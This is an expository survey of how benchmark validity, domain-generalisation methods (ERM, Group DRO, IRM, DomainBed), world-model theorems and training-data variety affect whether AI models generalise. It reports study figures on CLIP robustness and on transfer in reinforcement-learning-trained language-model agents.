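A benchmark score can misrepresent the ability it is meant to measure for several reasons. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K to explain the parts of a benchmark. Its makers wanted to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, so they chose school word problems and gave credit for answers that exactly match the correct one. A model may reason well but lose credit for writing its answer in an unexpected form. It may also do well on these problems but badly on others that need the same reasoning. AIME, an American mathematics competition that some benchmarks reuse, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and a high score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

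Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, even though a small lead on a small test may be due to chance. Just over half gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. The percentages are approximate, because pairs of experts who reviewed the same papers agreed only moderately.

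Raji and colleagues quote other researchers who know of no simple test for validity. One partial check is whether different tests of the same ability agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds that they should be distinguishable from tests of other abilities, since scores that all rise together can't show which ability has improved. We often have years of experience of what a person's exam result predicts about work or study, but the blog post *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* points out that a machine's result on the same exam may not predict the same things.

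Weak validity also makes Goodhart's law more of a problem. If a coding test consisted of the actual jobs a company wanted done, with careful checks on the results, most ways of raising the score would be useful to the company. The further a test is from the real task, the more ways there are to raise the score without doing the task better.

### Testing for consistency

Most benchmarks measure how often a model is right, and developers improve that number. A customer may care more about whether the model is right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind benchmark designed to measure this. Its 544 easy prompts come in families of four close variations on one task. In one prompt, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour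 of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Of the 18 models tested, the top five got between 96% and 98% of the prompts right on single attempts. But when a model had to answer all four variants correctly on repeated attempts to pass a family, those five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They scored 100% when they needed to succeed only once in four attempts, so they could do these tasks, but not every time.

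Part of this difference is arithmetic. Four attempts at each of four variants make 16 answers. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right, and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best models did much better than that, which means their errors were concentrated in a few families and they were completely consistent on most families. A company could therefore use such a model quite safely if it knew in advance which kinds of task the model was unreliable on.

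The scores are a poor measure of how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had failed. The first prompt in a family qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd in such a capable system. This puts the five models, two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, at a disadvantage, and later models from the same companies may be too.

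The benchmark's construct validity is also in question. It is meant to measure reliability, but 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where something was. More reasoning time helped much less with these errors than with text and symbols. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the 544 prompts include an image. A model with better visual perception could therefore score much higher without becoming more consistent at anything else.

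The benchmark is partly protected against the problems that affected SWE-bench, because Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private and a model that has memorised the answer to one prompt still has to solve its three variants. But a developer who wants a higher score can train on any number of generated pictures of mugs and neon signs. Rojas describes a public contest, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. The winning entries are expected to help shape later versions of the benchmark. Adding them would keep the test difficult, but each new version would be hardest for the models the contestants had tried to defeat.

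## Methods for training models that hold up under new data

Developers who expect their data to change can collect training data from several sources and record where each example came from. Suppose they train a model on X-rays from three hospitals and test it on X-rays from a fourth. If a mark in the corner of the image is correlated with pneumonia at one training hospital but not at another, a procedure that compares the hospitals could detect that the mark is unreliable. Researchers call each source of data a domain, and the problem of training a model to work on new sources *domain generalisation*.

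The developer has no X-rays from the fourth hospital, not even unlabelled ones, so any method has to assume that something true of the three known hospitals is also true of the fourth. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that different methods make different assumptions of this kind, and that nobody can test them in advance.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

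Let R₁, R₂, …, Rₘ be a model's average losses on m training sources. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) is the ordinary method, which pools all the data and minimises the average:

ERM: minimise (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2019, concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss:

Group DRO: minimise the largest of R₁, R₂, …, Rₘ

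In practice, Group DRO training gives more weight to groups with larger errors. How much this helps depends on how the groups are defined. With the 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, 10 of them on the wrong background, ERM selects the background rule, which scores 99%, over a shape rule that scores 97%. The developer could instead sort the photographs into four groups by animal and background. The background rule gets every cow on sand wrong, so its worst-group error is 100%, compared with about 3% for the shape rule if that rule's errors are evenly spread. Group DRO therefore selects the shape rule, but the developer has to know that backgrounds are a problem and label them first.

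### Coloured digits and invariance

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues wanted a method that could find the misleading cue by itself. They tested it on MNIST's handwritten digits, with a new task of telling 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped 25% of the labels at random, so even a perfect digit reader would be right only 75% of the time. Then they coloured each image red or green so that the colour usually matched the label in two training sources but rarely did in the test source.

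| Rule | First training source | Second training source | Test source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Go by the colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

Models trained with ERM rely on colour, which predicts the label 85% of the time if the two training sources are equally large. Models trained with group DRO do too, because even in the source where colour is least reliable, it predicts the label 80% of the time, compared with 75% for the digit. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, minimising the largest loss amounts to minimising a weighted average of the losses. No weighting of these two sources makes colour less accurate than the digit.

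Their alternative, *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), uses the difference between 80% and 90%. A model first turns each image into a *representation*, the features it will use, and a final classifier turns the representation into a probability. IRM looks for a representation for which the same classifier is best in every source.

1. If the representation is the colour, the best classifier gives red images an 80% chance of being 5–9 in the first source and a 90% chance in the second. No single classifier is best in both.
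2. If it is the colour and the digit together, the right probability when both point to the same label is 92% in the first source and 96% in the second, so this fails too.
3. If it is the digit alone, the right probability is 75% in both sources, so one classifier is best in both.

The best use of colour differs between the two sources only in the probabilities the classifier should assign. If the classifier gave only yes-or-no answers, "go by the colour" would be the best use of colour in both sources, and IRM would have no difference to detect.

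| Method | Accuracy in the training sources | Accuracy in the test source |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM largely removed the reliance on colour without anyone specifying that colour was the problem. A developer who knew this could do even better by converting the images to greyscale.

### How IRM can fail

Checking the condition exactly would mean solving a second optimisation problem inside the first, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead:

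minimise Σ Rₑ + λ × Σ (slopeₑ)², summed over the sources e

To get the slope, the developer multiplies the model's output (its log-odds) by a number w and calculates how fast the loss on that source changes with w at w = 1. If the model is overconfident on a source, a lower w would reduce the loss there, so the slope is not zero. The developer also chooses λ, which determines how much the penalty counts.

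A model that predicts from colour with a constant 85% confidence is overconfident in the first source and underconfident in the second. Its slopes are 0.087 and −0.087, so its penalty, the sum of their squares, is 0.015. A model that predicts from the digit with 75% confidence has no penalty, but its losses add up to 1.12, compared with 0.85 for the colour model. IRM therefore prefers the colour model, as ERM does, unless λ is above about 19.

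A penalty of zero does not guarantee the right representation either. A model can be overconfident about some images in a source and underconfident about others, so the errors cancel and the slope is zero. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes how the practical version of IRM fails on variants of the coloured digits, most clearly when colour is the reliable cue and the digit is not. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that IRM, run with its inventors' code on another set of coloured digits, never did better than ERM, while a model trained on greyscale images worked perfectly.

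The mathematical guarantee is also limited. Arjovsky and colleagues prove, for linear models, that a rule that is invariant across the training sources stays invariant in new ones, provided there are enough training sources and they differ sufficiently. With 100 input features and a representation that keeps 10 independent combinations of them, the theorem requires more than 100 sources, though two or three were enough in their experiments. They could not prove a corresponding result for nonlinear models, which include all neural networks of practical interest.

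### DomainBed and the choice of settings

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of other methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) sorts them into four families. Some make the features of different sources similar, and some hide part of the training sources to simulate a test on new data. Others alter the training images to cover possible changes, or penalise solutions that seem unlikely to work on new data. Researchers had tested their own methods on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings, so nobody could tell which worked best.

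Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare such methods under equal conditions. They tested ERM and eight specialised methods on seven image datasets, holding out each source in turn for testing. For each method, they tried 20 random combinations of settings such as λ and the learning rate. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy on the held-out sources for each type of data used to choose among the 20 combinations.

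| Data for choosing the settings | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | Best of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back examples from the training sources | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| Each training source, left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
| Examples from the test source | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% |

No method beat ERM by as much as one point on average, however the researchers chose the settings. Their version of ERM also beat the special methods' best published averages on the four datasets where they made that comparison. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it classified 85.7% of images correctly, against a best published average of 84.5%. They suspect this is because they used a larger network, tuned it carefully and made random changes to the training images, such as crops and shifts of colour. Special methods might gain from the same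 improvements, so the result does not show that they are useless. IRM and Group DRO trail ERM in the first row mostly because of their results on one dataset, DomainNet.

The coloured digits show why the choice of data for setting λ matters. When models were chosen using held-back examples from the training sources, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. When they were chosen using examples from the test source, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. In the training sources, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and the digit only 75%, so a developer who compares models on that data picks a λ too small to have any effect. To see that a larger λ is better, the developer needs examples with the colours reversed, which exist only in the test source.

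Researchers who tune a new method on the test source are using data that a real developer would not have. Comparing that method with empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is then unfair unless ERM was tuned the same way. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept such tuning as a valid benchmark, and recommend treating a method as incomplete if it does not include a rule for choosing its settings.

Later work has mostly strengthened the case for careful tuning. *ERM++* (2023) reports that a better-tuned ERM outperformed all the recent special methods on DomainBed. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) includes new runs of ERM and of IB-ERM, a variant that limits how much information the model keeps about its input. On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations, IB-ERM scored 50.3% in the new run, down from its published 56.4%. ERM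 scored 49.0%, up from 46.1% in an earlier benchmark. Rerunning ERM therefore changed its score by 2.9 points, more than the 1.3 points separating the two methods in the new runs.

### Accuracy on the line

Methods that improve accuracy on familiar data often improve it on unfamiliar data as well. When models' accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test is plotted against their accuracy on the original, the points fall nearly on a straight line, a pattern researchers call *accuracy on the line*. Where it holds, a developer can prepare for new data just by building a model that is more accurate on familiar data, although its scores on new data will still be lower.

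The coloured digits are an exception. The ERM model did best in the training sources and worst in the test source because it relied on a cue whose relationship to the label reversed. If models that exploit a misleading cue do better on both familiar and unfamiliar data, the cue still helps in both, and the benchmark cannot show whether a model would cope without it. A rising line is therefore encouraging for that particular shift, but it isn't evidence of robustness to misleading cues in general.

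Averages can hide the same problem. DomainBed holds out each of the three sources of coloured digits in turn. Colour usually matches the label in two of them and is reversed in the third. When one of the first two is held out, the training data includes the reversed source, so colour predicts the label there no better than chance, and ERM should learn the digit and score 75%. When the reversed source is held out, ERM should learn the colour and score 10%. The average of 75, 75 and 10 is 53%, close to the 52.0% that ERM scored. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports this split between good and very bad results for several methods. Adding a second source with mostly reversed colours brought the worst result much closer to the typical one, since the training data then always included at least one such source.

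Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether their datasets are the right ones. Somebody who wants to classify cartoons would normally collect some labelled cartoons rather than train on photographs. The two researchers suggest using images from different hospitals, or of driving in different cities, instead. WILDS, a benchmark that other researchers released later in 2020, has more realistic shifts like these, between hospitals, wildlife cameras and regions of the world.

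### Retests on pretrained models

DomainBed's larger networks were pretrained on ImageNet before they were trained on any of the benchmark's datasets. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises the usual definition of domain generalisation for ignoring such pretraining. The omission matters much more now that developers start from models with far broader training, such as CLIP, which was trained on images and captions from the web.

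*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) compares two ways of training a linear classifier on features from pretrained models. ERM trains on the pooled data, and DI-ERM also uses information about which source each image came from. The table gives average accuracy on PACS.

| Pretrained model | ERM | DI-ERM |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 87.63% | 89.04% |
| CLIP, large | 98.59% | 98.59% |

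The special method gained 1.4 points with the weaker features and nothing with the stronger ones. Replacing the features made an 11-point difference. For a developer working on a task like PACS, the choice of pretrained model therefore matters far more than the choice between these two objectives.

But PACS hardly tests CLIP on unfamiliar data, because CLIP was trained on images from the web, which is full of cartoons and sketches. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that such leakage often compromises these evaluations. Existing methods for robust fine-tuning did significantly worse on harder tests. The paper also warns that forcing a pretrained model to ignore all differences between sources could erase useful features that it learned from varied data. IRM and related methods try to remove these differences, so they make more sense for models that start with little knowledge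 than for pretrained ones.

*Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of methods for labelling every pixel in an image, reports that older methods tried to extract general features from the training sources, while newer ones try to preserve what a pretrained model has already learned. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reliably preserve this. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) reports that fine-tuning all or part of a pretrained model of anatomy did worse on every dataset than the paper's own method, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged.

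### What an adaptable agent must have learned

These methods are all meant to produce a model that holds up under new data. Other researchers study what such a model must have learned. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that adapts to a wide enough range of shifts must have learned a causal model of whatever produces its data.

A *causal model* specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. Unlike a table of correlations, it can predict the effects of an *intervention*, a change that somebody imposes from outside. In Richens and Everitt's example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have already received some treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but has to work out, without experimenting on the patients, how it changes their diseases and symptoms.

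The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent is a doctor who should treat a patient if the chance of a disease is above 50%. We tell the doctor that an earlier drug has cured a randomly chosen fraction q of the patients who had the disease, and ask for a decision at many values of q. If the doctor always decides correctly and stops treating when q passes 37.5%, then the chance p of having had the disease before the drug satisfies (1 − 0.375) × p = 0.5, so p is 80%. If the switching point moves when we ask the same questions about patients whose diet somebody has changed, then diet affects the disease.

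Richens and Everitt show that someone who asks enough questions like these can recover the whole causal model of everything that affects the agent's success, except in some finely balanced cases. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the recovered model is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, anyone with the correct causal model can work out good decisions for new shifts and new goals.

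The result relies on strong assumptions. The agent has to make nearly optimal decisions under every shift in a very large set, including changes to variables it can't observe. The best decision has to depend on the environment, but the agent's decision must not affect the part of the environment that determines its success. A classifier meets this last condition, but a chess player doesn't, because each move changes the position. The agent is allowed to know which shift has occurred, which makes the result stronger, because any knowledge it needs with this help is also needed without it.

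The theorem does not provide a training method. An agent can't learn which causal model is right if its data fit several, as data from a single source usually do. For example, a table of how often each colour occurs with each label is the same whether the label determines the colour or the colour determines the label, but the two models predict different results if somebody repaints the images. Ordinary labelled data therefore can't identify the right model without further assumptions or information about the effects of a change.

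### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that face new goals in an unchanging environment. Such an agent must have learned a *predictive* model, which gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. The agent's goals can be sequences of sub-goals, such as "reach the workshop, then fix the machine", or choices between sequences.

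The proof again uses questions with two options. Suppose a lever opens a door 30% of the time. The agent presses a red or a blue button, and the lever is then pulled 100 times. If the agent pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The best choice is blue when k is below 30 and red when k is 30 or more. Someone who sees only which button the agent presses at each k can therefore work out that the lever opens the door 30% of the time.

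If n is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence, and the agent's chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, then the error in the recovered probability is at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the lever, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points of the true 30%. Agents that can handle longer sequences must have more accurate models. But for an event with a probability of 1%, the same formula allows an error of 1.5 points, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. It may then lack the knowledge it would need in a rare emergency.

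The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. It does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such agents can choose perfectly without their choices revealing any of the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption. The recovered model was still fairly accurate, and it improved as the agents became able to handle longer sequences.

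These results are compatible with the orbit model's failure to learn Newton's law, because they require success at every goal in a large set, and predicting orbits accurately is only one narrow task. They also don't apply directly to KataGo, which loses to an opponent that a good amateur can beat. Current language models can attempt a very wide range of tasks, but the theorem requires a success rate near the best possible on all of them, which nobody has shown.

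Neither theorem shows how an agent uses what it has learned. Richens and colleagues say their proof establishes that the agent's choices encode the model, not that the agent plans with it. They also argue that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. If two things always change together, an agent may be able to reach every goal without knowing which causes the other, until somebody intervenes on one.

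*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. Agents may now act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. This method of proof requires the limit because an agent that chooses between the red and blue buttons by coin toss always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing about the lever. Agents may also have incomplete information about the current state, and the theorem holds even if all states look the same to them.

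Cifuentes explains this seemingly impossible result by the kind of goals used in the proof. The goals have no time limit, so an agent can wander at random until it happens to reach the lever. They also refer to the true state of the world, so the agent can succeed without noticing. It only needs to know which of the two outcomes is more likely. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent that sees nothing could be optimal without knowing anything about the world behind its observations. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

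## Whether broader training data gives broader ability

A model trained only on photographs often fails on cartoons, and the obvious remedy is to add cartoons to its training data. Developers can do the same for every style of picture and every kind of task, until the model has practised almost everything. If the model then does well on a test, it may have learned something from the variety that it can reuse on unfamiliar material. Or its training data may now be so broad that they include material like the test, in which case the test no longer measures how the model handles unfamiliar material.

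A developer can expect a model with reusable skill to help with new kinds of cases, but will have to collect more data for each new kind if the model only handles cases like those in its training data. Researchers have tried to tell reusable skill from this narrower ability by training models with and without the material that resembles the test.

### Effective robustness

Where accuracy on the line holds, a high score on a shifted test may only mean that a model is good in general. *Effective robustness* corrects for this. Researchers plot the accuracy of many baseline models on an ordinary test and a shifted one, fit a curve β through the points, and measure how far above the curve a new model lies:

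effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on the ordinary test)

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test, while CLIP models lose about 6. A CLIP model that scores 75% on the original test should therefore score about 69% on the new one, compared with 63% for a typical ImageNet-trained model with the same original score. This 6-point difference is the CLIP model's effective robustness. The measure needs to be read together with accuracy, because a model that guesses at random loses no accuracy when the images change.

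Before CLIP, very little raised effective robustness. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Models that were robust to artificial changes, such as added noise, were often not robust to natural differences between collections of photographs. The main thing that helped was training on larger and more diverse datasets, which improved robustness in several cases but came nowhere near closing the performance gap.

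CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. It learned from 400 million images by matching each one with its caption, and it classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Fang and colleagues therefore tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of images, where the images came from, the captions, the phrases used at test time, and the matching objective.

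To test the effect of the captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with ordinary category labels. The two models were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than the original CLIP. They then pretrained a network on about 15 million Flickr images without captions, and fine-tuned it on about a ninth of those images, which they had labelled by searching the captions for category names. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full captions.

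Earlier work had shown that training on a smaller random sample of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Different phrases and matching objectives also made little difference. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from which images it learned from. Captions helped indirectly, by allowing the use of varied, unlabelled images.

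### Removing the sketches

Several of the shifted tests consist of sketches, paintings and other artwork. CLIP might have done well on them because its training images included many near-duplicates of the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked for near-duplicates in LAION-400M, a public collection used to train open versions of CLIP. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in one sketch test, compared with only 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches but only 35% of those with no close match.

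The team then removed every training image that was more similar to a test image than any ImageNet image was, and retrained CLIP. Its scores on the corresponding tests fell only slightly, so near-copies were not the main reason for its success.

But removing copies of particular sketches leaves all the other sketches in the training data. A year later, some of the same researchers found that at least 6.4% of the images in one of the earlier filtered datasets were still *renditions*, their term for sketches, paintings, clip art and similar pictures (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled thousands of images by hand, trained classifiers to recognise renditions and natural images, and used the classifiers to build a training set of 57 million natural images. They also cleaned the tests, many of which contained images of the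 wrong kind. The table compares CLIP models trained from scratch on equally large datasets.

| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random selection from the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell from 39.6% to 17.8%, while accuracy on natural images did not fall. The proportion of accuracy lost was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more natural images did not solve the problem. The random selection also contained many images that were hard to classify as natural images or renditions, but the middle row shows that adding clear renditions is enough to restore the lost accuracy.

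Most of CLIP's apparent ability to handle a new style therefore came from having seen that style. Yet 17.8% is far better than guessing, so the model did learn something from photographs that it could use on drawings. Models trained on more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

### What kind of variety helps

A model trained on paintings and clip art as well as photographs might be better at recognising what a sketch shows, even if it has never seen a sketch before. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by controlling which styles and categories CLIP saw in training. All their models trained on photographs of every category, and the training sets were of comparable size. The models were then tested on sketches of certain categories and had to choose each answer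 from a list that also included other categories.

| Training data in addition to photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other categories on the answer list | 19.2% |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of other categories on the answer list | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of categories not on the answer list | 36.9% |
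| Four other styles, and sketches that include the test categories | 44.3% |

Adding four other styles raised accuracy by more than ten points, even though none of them was sketching. This is good evidence that variety can teach a model something reusable. Some training sketches, however, did not help. A model that has seen sketches of cats but none of dogs may learn that every sketch shows a category it has seen sketched, and so label a sketched dog a cat. Kempf and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the training sketches with sketches of things that were not possible answers, and accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. The replacements came from a different collection, so the quality or number of sketches may have contributed to the gain.

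The best training set without sketches of the test categories closed 70% of the performance gap between training on photographs alone and training on the full set. Closing the rest required sketches of those categories. Even the varied training sets did not produce good generalisation to Quickdraw, a collection of very rough doodles. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to the doodles having little in common with the other styles, which left the model with few features to reuse.

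### Generated worlds

A program can generate new games almost without limit, whereas somebody has to find or draw each new style of picture. DeepMind's XLand (2021) generates three-dimensional spaces with ramps and movable objects, and combines simple conditions into goals, such as holding one object while standing near another. Other players may have goals that conflict with the agent's.

Many tasks from such a generator would be useless for practice, because the agent would always succeed or always fail at them. XLand's training procedure therefore tested the agent on newly generated tasks and kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard. The selection changed as the agent improved. Researchers call such a sequence of tasks a *curriculum*. The trained agents could earn rewards in hand-made games they had never practised, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

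DeepMind's AdA (2023) went further by giving an agent several attempts at each task and a memory that lasted between attempts. Some rules were hidden, such as which objects combine to make another, so the agent had to experiment. On hand-made tasks it improved within a few attempts, roughly as fast as people did, without any change to its parameters. These tests used the same kind of space, objects and controls as the practice tasks, so they are better evidence of an ability to handle new rules and goals than of an ability to handle an unfamiliar setting.

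Selecting tasks by difficulty matters for language models too. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison. With 16 attempts and a 1% chance of success on each, all 16 fail 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶). With a 50% chance, the attempts almost never all get the same result.

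Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, trained language models to learn from one task to the next, much as AdA learned from one attempt to the next. In one of their games, the model must cross a grid without falling into a hole, using buttons marked A, B, C and D. Each new environment randomly assigns the four directions to the buttons and keeps that assignment for a sequence of tasks. After each task, the model writes itself a note for the next one. Training rewards good notes indirectly, through the model's success on later tasks.

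| Qwen3-8B, success rate | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First task in an environment | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Fourth task in the same environment | 0.28 | 0.76 |

Skill can't guarantee success on the first task. If three of the four squares around the start are holes, a player who doesn't know what the buttons do falls into one 75% of the time. The gain from the first task to the fourth is more informative than the score on the first task, and training raised that gain from 0.10 to 0.31.

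After training only on this game, the model also did better at a game of combining elements and at simulated computer-terminal tasks. But in sequences of different terminal tasks, it did no better on later tasks than on earlier ones, so it may have improved at solving single tasks rather than at learning from one task to the next. Chen and colleagues warn that the cause is still unclear. They also trained a 27-billion-parameter model on three kinds of simulated science and engineering task, and it closely matched the frontier model Qwen3.8-Max on those kinds of task. This shows how much targeted practice can achieve, but it doesn't show that the practice improves performance on other kinds of task.

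### From one environment to another

A more direct test of transfer is to train an agent in one environment and run it in others. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, using two small language models from 2024 and five text-based environments. WebShop is an online shop, SearchQA involves answering questions with a search engine, and TextCraft involves crafting items from recipes. ALFWorld is a set of household tasks, and BabyAI is a simple grid world. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

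| Training environment | Score there before training | Score there after training | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.6 | 86.5 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 31.2 | 46.1 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 33.6 | 80.9 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 26.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 67.0 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

The model gained an average of 41 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 in the others. But within one environment, it generalised very well from easy tasks to hard ones. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

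Some training environments had large effects that the averages don't show. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, apparently because the agent learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. Training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that agents came to depend on the list, a shortcut that the other environments did not reward.

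Training in several environments does not necessarily solve this. When the researchers trained a model in all five environments, either one after another or mixed together, it did well in all of them. But they tested it only in environments it had trained in, so the results cannot show whether the variety would have helped in a sixth. They tested this more directly by training agents in two environments and evaluating them in the other three. The results were largely similar to those from training in a single environment, and adding a second environment sometimes made them worse. An agent trained on TextCraft scored 38.3 on WebShop, and further training on BabyAI reduced its score to 23.0.

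Training order also mattered. Agents trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher on TextCraft than agents trained on the same two in reverse order. A list of the training environments is therefore not enough to predict how far the resulting ability extends.

### Imitation and reward

Developers also choose how a model learns from its tasks. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to reproduce worked answers, usually written by people or a stronger model. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model's own answers when they are correct.

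Two studies from 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning (RL) transfers better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate examples. In one task from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu and colleagues, models had to combine the values of playing cards to reach a given number, and the test changed the values of the face cards. Models trained with RL did better under the new rule than models trained with SFT. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues reported that RL on mathematics could improve a model's performance in other domains, and that it generalised better than SFT.

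Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the result depends heavily on the model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' work, using the same reinforcement-learning procedure for both, and then tested them on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. The table gives some of the results.

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
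|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a text) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

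On 8 of the 14 benchmarks, one model improved and the other got worse. Both improved on two and got worse on four. Some changes were under a point and may be noise, but those in planning and tool use are too large to easily dismiss as noise.

A weakness of the comparison is that Gemma had already had instruction training and Qwen had not, so Qwen had more to gain from learning to set out an answer properly, as the base models trained on simple games probably did. After training, the two models' planning scores were almost equal, which suggests that Qwen was partly catching up. But catching up can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen got worse at following instructions and using tools. In one failure, it made the correct tool call but then invented the tool's reply and repeated the call.

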